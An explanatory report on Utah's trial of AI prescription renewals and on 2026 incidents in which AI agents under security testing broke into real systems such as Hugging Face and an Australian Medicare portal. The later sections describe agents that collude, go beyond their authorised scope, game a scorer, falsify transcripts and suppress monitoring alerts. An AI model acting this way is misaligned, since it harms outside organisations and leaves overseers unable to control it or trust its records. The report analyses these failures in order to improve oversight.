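The agreement lists 192 products, including contraceptives, vitamins, ordinary painkillers and common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

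The list doesn't fit these exclusions very well. It includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set by blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant, according to the memorandum. It also includes a headache drug containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, although the state has said the AI won't handle addictive substances. The office had several riskier drugs removed before the launch, so some of these three drugs may not have been available to patients.

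In May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed further limits. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients on blood thinners such as apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, get a first renewal of only 30 days and see a doctor at about day 90. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists one drug as removed and the process for certain others as clarified.

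### One renewal, from selfie to pharmacy

Suppose a man in Salt Lake City takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. Under the agreement, his request would go roughly like this:

1. He confirms that he is in Utah and shares a selfie and photo ID, a step that Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also describes.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name, drug and dose.
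3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests he should have had.
5. The AI either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It must pass on cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication, and he can ask for a doctor at any time.
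6. In the first phase, a doctor reviews the renewal before it goes out.
7. The pharmacy receives the renewal, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The fee was 4 dollars at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

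Each source of data leaves something out:

| What the AI relies on | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Photo of the bottle | His doctor has since told him to stop taking the drug |
| Pharmacy records | He collected the pills but didn't take them, or a recent blood test was abnormal |
| His own answers | He has kidney disease and doesn't know it |

Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist could at least measure a patient's blood pressure. If the patient's kidneys are failing, lisinopril can raise his potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms at first. A reviewing doctor who sees only what the AI saw would probably approve the renewal too, so the case would count as an agreement between the doctor and the AI.

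The policy office answers that many ordinary renewals are based on no better information. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own files, and doctors who cover for colleagues often approve requests with little review. But it concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because past test results matter most in chronic illness, which Doctronic treats. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. A strict requirement could shut out many of the people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. Making both optional seems a sensible compromise for allergy tablets, but a weak one for drugs like lisinopril.

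### Removing the doctor in stages

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Under the agreement as signed, doctors would review the first 250 patients across all nine classes of drug before phase 2. If 2 percent of those patients took a blood thinner, doctors would check only five such patients. Becker's reported a much stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class.

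Even for the whole list, 250 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. A dangerous error that affects one patient in 500 would probably not occur among them. The sampling in phase 3 is also too sparse to catch rare errors reliably. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a random 5 percent sample would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time.

Doctronic's agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required score for any of them. The state was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000.

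Doctronic's founders had said that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, and in July the company expected to drop advance review soon. But the trial was still in phase 1 in October, which suggests that either few patients had signed up or the state wasn't satisfied.

### What the first results show

Utah has published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed on the other 28 percent, and doctors considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* emphasises the agreement, but the disagreements are more informative. For every 100 requests, the percentages work out to roughly this:

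| The AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | 19 | 9 |

The nine unnecessary referrals took extra time. The six disputed renewals matter more, because in phase 3 most of them would go straight to the pharmacy. Overall agreement was about 85 percent. If both companies measure agreement the same way, that is far below the level the state requires of Legion.

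Some of these disagreements may be harmless. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", based on Doctronic's own analyses. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but the AI's errors could still be worse than the doctors'. For example, the AI might renew a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, while two doctors may differ only over whether to supply 30 days or 90.

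The public results give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. The reviewers work for Doctronic, and like Anthropic's testers, they may pay less attention as they approve more renewals. The state could check for this as Anthropic did, by slipping in invented patients for whom renewal would be dangerous.

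At three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. But a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect the decline with a renewal. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. To justify removing the doctors, Utah would need to compare later hospital visits, side effects and lapsed prescriptions with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Independent doctors with access to full medical records should also check a sample, because they could find errors that neither the AI nor the first reviewer could see.

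### The company's study and the outside tests

Before the trial, the main evidence was a study by Doctronic's own scientists of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. The study didn't test renewals, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that no independent experts had reviewed it. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 percent of cases, probably referring to this study, but the match rate on actual renewals was 91 percent.

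Utah has since started an independent evaluation, and Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies by the end of 2026. Neither appears to have published results yet.

Outside security testers found that the system may be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to manipulate it. The policy office replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits block controlled substances. Excluding opioids and stimulants does reduce the incentive to cheat. Doctronic doesn't appear to have responded specifically to the findings. After criticism from the medical board, Pavelle said in a general statement to News From The States that the company was taking part in the process as designed, with safeguards and physician participation.

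### Insurance and the 200-dollar cap

According to Becker's, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. The agreement does not appear to require insurance, though it makes Doctronic cover any claims against the two state agencies.

The policy office found that Doctronic's terms of service worked against patients. The terms disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap for most patients would be $200. If these terms held up in court, the company's insurance would be of little use to an injured patient, because a liability insurer pays only what the company owes. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The state's slides later listed updated liability terms among the changes to the trial.

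### Lapsed prescriptions and the doctors' objections

The case for the trial is that many people stop taking drugs they need. The office cites estimates that link failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A $4 renewal at midnight could clearly help someone about to run out of blood pressure pills. But the estimates also include people who forget their pills, can't afford them or stop because of side effects, and faster renewals would do little for most of them.

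In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board's chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when he sees them after six months.

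The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors still reviewed every renewal and that other medical professionals had vetted the plan. This is a good answer for phase 1, but the board's main objection applies to the later phases. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals that a doctor hasn't approved in advance, and argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the renewals are safe.

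Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' economic interests. Doctors do have such interests, but their point about missing test results can still be right, and the policy office accepted part of it.

### The FDA and other states

States regulate doctors, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The company's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought any.

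The FDA has not claimed authority over the trial. In January it said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's summary of Politico's reporting. In July, a spokesperson said only that the FDA had authorised no AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. A later administration could take a different view. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Doctronic might try to rely on this exemption in phase 1, but it would struggle to do so in phase 3, when clinicians would not see most renewals.

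No other state appears to have started a similar renewal trial. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Doctronic has held talks in several states, including Arizona and Wyoming, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says most of the drugs in Utah's trial are low-risk but warns that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to much broader ones.

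Utah is already expanding its trials. By October it also had trials with Legion, Nolla Health and August AI, and Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla's AI can recommend a first prescription for mild or moderate acne from photos of an adult's face, though doctors check the prescriptions for now. The treatments are all applied to the skin, so the risk is fairly low. But Nolla's AI has to assess the condition itself, without the earlier clinician's decision that a renewal starts from.

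## Security tests in which agents reached real systems

Breaking into a computer system is normally a crime, but a company can hire someone to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. An authorised security test has a named target, a permitted scope and the owner's consent. Utah similarly lets Doctronic's AI do something that would otherwise be illegal, under a written agreement that sets limits.

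Suppose a shop hires a tester to attack its website, which connects to a payment company's servers. The shop can't consent on the payment company's behalf, so a careful tester leaves those servers alone and mentions the connection in the report. A human tester who attacks them anyway risks prosecution. An AI agent can't be prosecuted, so it stops only if it follows its instructions or something outside the model blocks it.

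AI developers run agents in security tests mainly to learn what a new model can do before they release it. The agents usually attack practice targets on isolated computers that the developer controls. Anthropic expected many of the riskiest actions in its study to come from such tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a released model needs, and therefore tests with fewer safeguards. If a model refuses every task, testers learn little about what it could do for a criminal who got around the refusals. But testing with fewer safeguards leaves the isolation as almost the only protection for people outside the test.

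### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in practice software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

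The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and their activity had dropped sharply. Most of the attack came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, though agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. California later said in a lawsuit, as reported by Infobae, that repairing the damage took Hugging Face's whole security team two weeks. Agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

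OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 6 percent of them joined the message exchange. But of the 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack, and so came into contact with the others, over 90 percent quickly joined in. The average over all agents is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves once others start sending it requests.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". The second agent could not authorise the attack, because only Hugging Face could have agreed to it. Some agents refused to take part.

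### What the agents were looking for

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues, writing in August, think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

Many agents had already cheated to get the "flag", a piece of text that serves as proof that an agent has solved its task. They assumed that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

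Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a lot. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is a sensible response, and the company could test it by including tasks it knows to be impossible and counting how many agents stop.

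The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove their behaviour. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. Companies should therefore store records of agents' actions where the agents can't alter them.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand transcripts and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). We mostly have to rely on OpenAI for information about the warnings before the attack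 and the response after it.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's account of the warnings is fairly critical of the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of unauthorised internet access. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff investigated and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response didn't realise that agents were using it to communicate. The security tests then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

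Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion the next day and announced this on 21 July.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. California alleges that OpenAI became aware of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. These accounts are probably compatible, if OpenAI learned of an internal problem from the alert and discovered how far it had spread only through the exchange with Hugging Face.

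OpenAI did not monitor models' reasoning during these tests, but it says its current system for doing so would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

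OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That would be much faster than eight days, but it depends on staff receiving an alert.

### Other breaches, and the 8 percent figure

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

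In a misconfigured test, the boundary may be missing or in the wrong place, so an agent can reach a real system without breaking out. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past an existing boundary. This difference matters much more to the testers than to the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. Testers could prevent the first kind of failure by checking the settings before each test, while the second needs stronger isolation and someone watching.

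The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs, so the share of runs affected is

10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2 percent.

Dividing 19 by 122, which gives almost 16 percent, would count some runs more than once. The uncertainty is also large because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the true share under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 14 percent.

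We can't apply this figure to ordinary use, because someone who asks an agent to sort invoices doesn't give it a difficult security task or the tools for one. Released products also usually have more safeguards than models under test. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than 100-fold. An unsanctioned action can also be minor, so the 10 affected runs may not all be breaches.

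A much lower rate could still mean many incidents, because people use agents so often. At a hypothetical rate of one unauthorised access per 100,000 tasks, a service that handled ten million tasks a day would have 100 incidents daily. Agents can break into systems without having been given a security task, as one did in Australia.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal publishes information such as billing rates and the cost and use of medicines, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the portal's blocks, and Mynavi News reports that it also wrote to files on the system.

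OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company discovered the incident while reviewing earlier evaluations, so the models were probably being tested here too, but on research rather than hacking. In that respect the incident is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because many people ask agents to look up public statistics.

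The agent does not seem to have reached patient data. Mynavi News reports that the exposed data included health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed personal information. These assurances are plausible because the portal exists to publish statistics, but the government's systems failed to detect the access at the time, so their records may be incomplete. Albanese also said that three other systems might have been affected, belonging to a national health institute, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

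The government heard about the breach 84 days after it happened:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 84 |
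| 15 September | The agency reports it to Australia's cyber security centre | 89 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days. It then took another 30 days to notify anyone, and doesn't appear to have explained why. Altman may not have known when he met the deputy prime minister, but this would mean OpenAI hadn't told its own chief executive about a break-in at a foreign government's website.

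The message went to a mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, which slowed its progress to ministers. The government caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the latest report on the case, describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. The government has set up a taskforce to examine why nobody detected the breach and whether OpenAI is criminally liable.

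### What developers have to disclose

Reporting deadlines like HIPAA's cover only personal data, so they wouldn't apply if the agent saw only statistics and file names. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. That term mainly covers deaths, injuries and other signs of catastrophic risk, so it could easily exclude a break-in at a statistics website.

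Disclosure of these incidents depends heavily on the companies. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing them and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to Infobae.

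The other 50 or more could be trivial. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing when each incident happened, when staff noticed it, whose system the agent reached and when the owner was told. These details would not help an attacker if OpenAI waited to publish them until the owner had fixed the problem.

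### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that the company broke a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief". This means it believes them to be true but has not yet proved them in court. Some already have support from elsewhere:

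| What California alleges | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI's timeline and the outside researchers' count broadly agree |
| OpenAI missed or ignored warnings | OpenAI admits that it should have responded earlier |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | The state attributes this to OpenAI, but the cases vary in unknown ways |
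| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Disputed; OpenAI says agents combined previously unknown flaws |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | No court has decided this |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The dispute over foreseeability depends partly on whether OpenAI had to foresee the particular flaws its agents would find or only the general danger. It may have had no way to predict the flaws. But staff had seen an agent get unauthorised internet access in May, so the general danger was not new to them by July.

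OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The breaches at Anthropic and Google support his first point, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas in the state's investigation with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court could check that claim against what the company handed over.

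California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, or about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack did. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

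The nuisance claim also requires the court to weigh the harm against the value of the testing. A developer that stopped testing dangerous abilities would know less about the models it releases, which could put the public at greater risk. But California objects to tests without adequate isolation or monitoring, and OpenAI has tightened both since July.

Other states had acted earlier. A coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That statement wrongly describes the experimental model as "released"; OpenAI had used it only internally. Alabama opened an investigation in August and Texas in October, according to Kommersant's *В США возбудили дело в отношении OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов на банки*.

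Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter in late November, as reported in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court appears to have ruled on them by early December.

### Arizona's criminal investigation

On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies or any banks. No charges appear to have followed by early December. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

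Infobae notes that nobody has said what the agents did inside the banks or reported any affected customers. The phrase could refer to agents that escaped from a test, as at Hugging Face, or to agents that customers had given their passwords to. Large banks were already blocking agents of the second kind. The two cases would raise very different legal questions, because in the second the customer, at least, had agreed to the access.

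Even if an agent escaped from a test and entered a bank's systems, its developer could be hard to prosecute. Computer crime laws often require someone to have knowingly accessed a system without permission, and the developer's staff may have learned of the access only afterwards. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff knew that agents were getting out and let the tests continue. To prove this, they would need the company's internal messages and alerts as well as the banks' access records.
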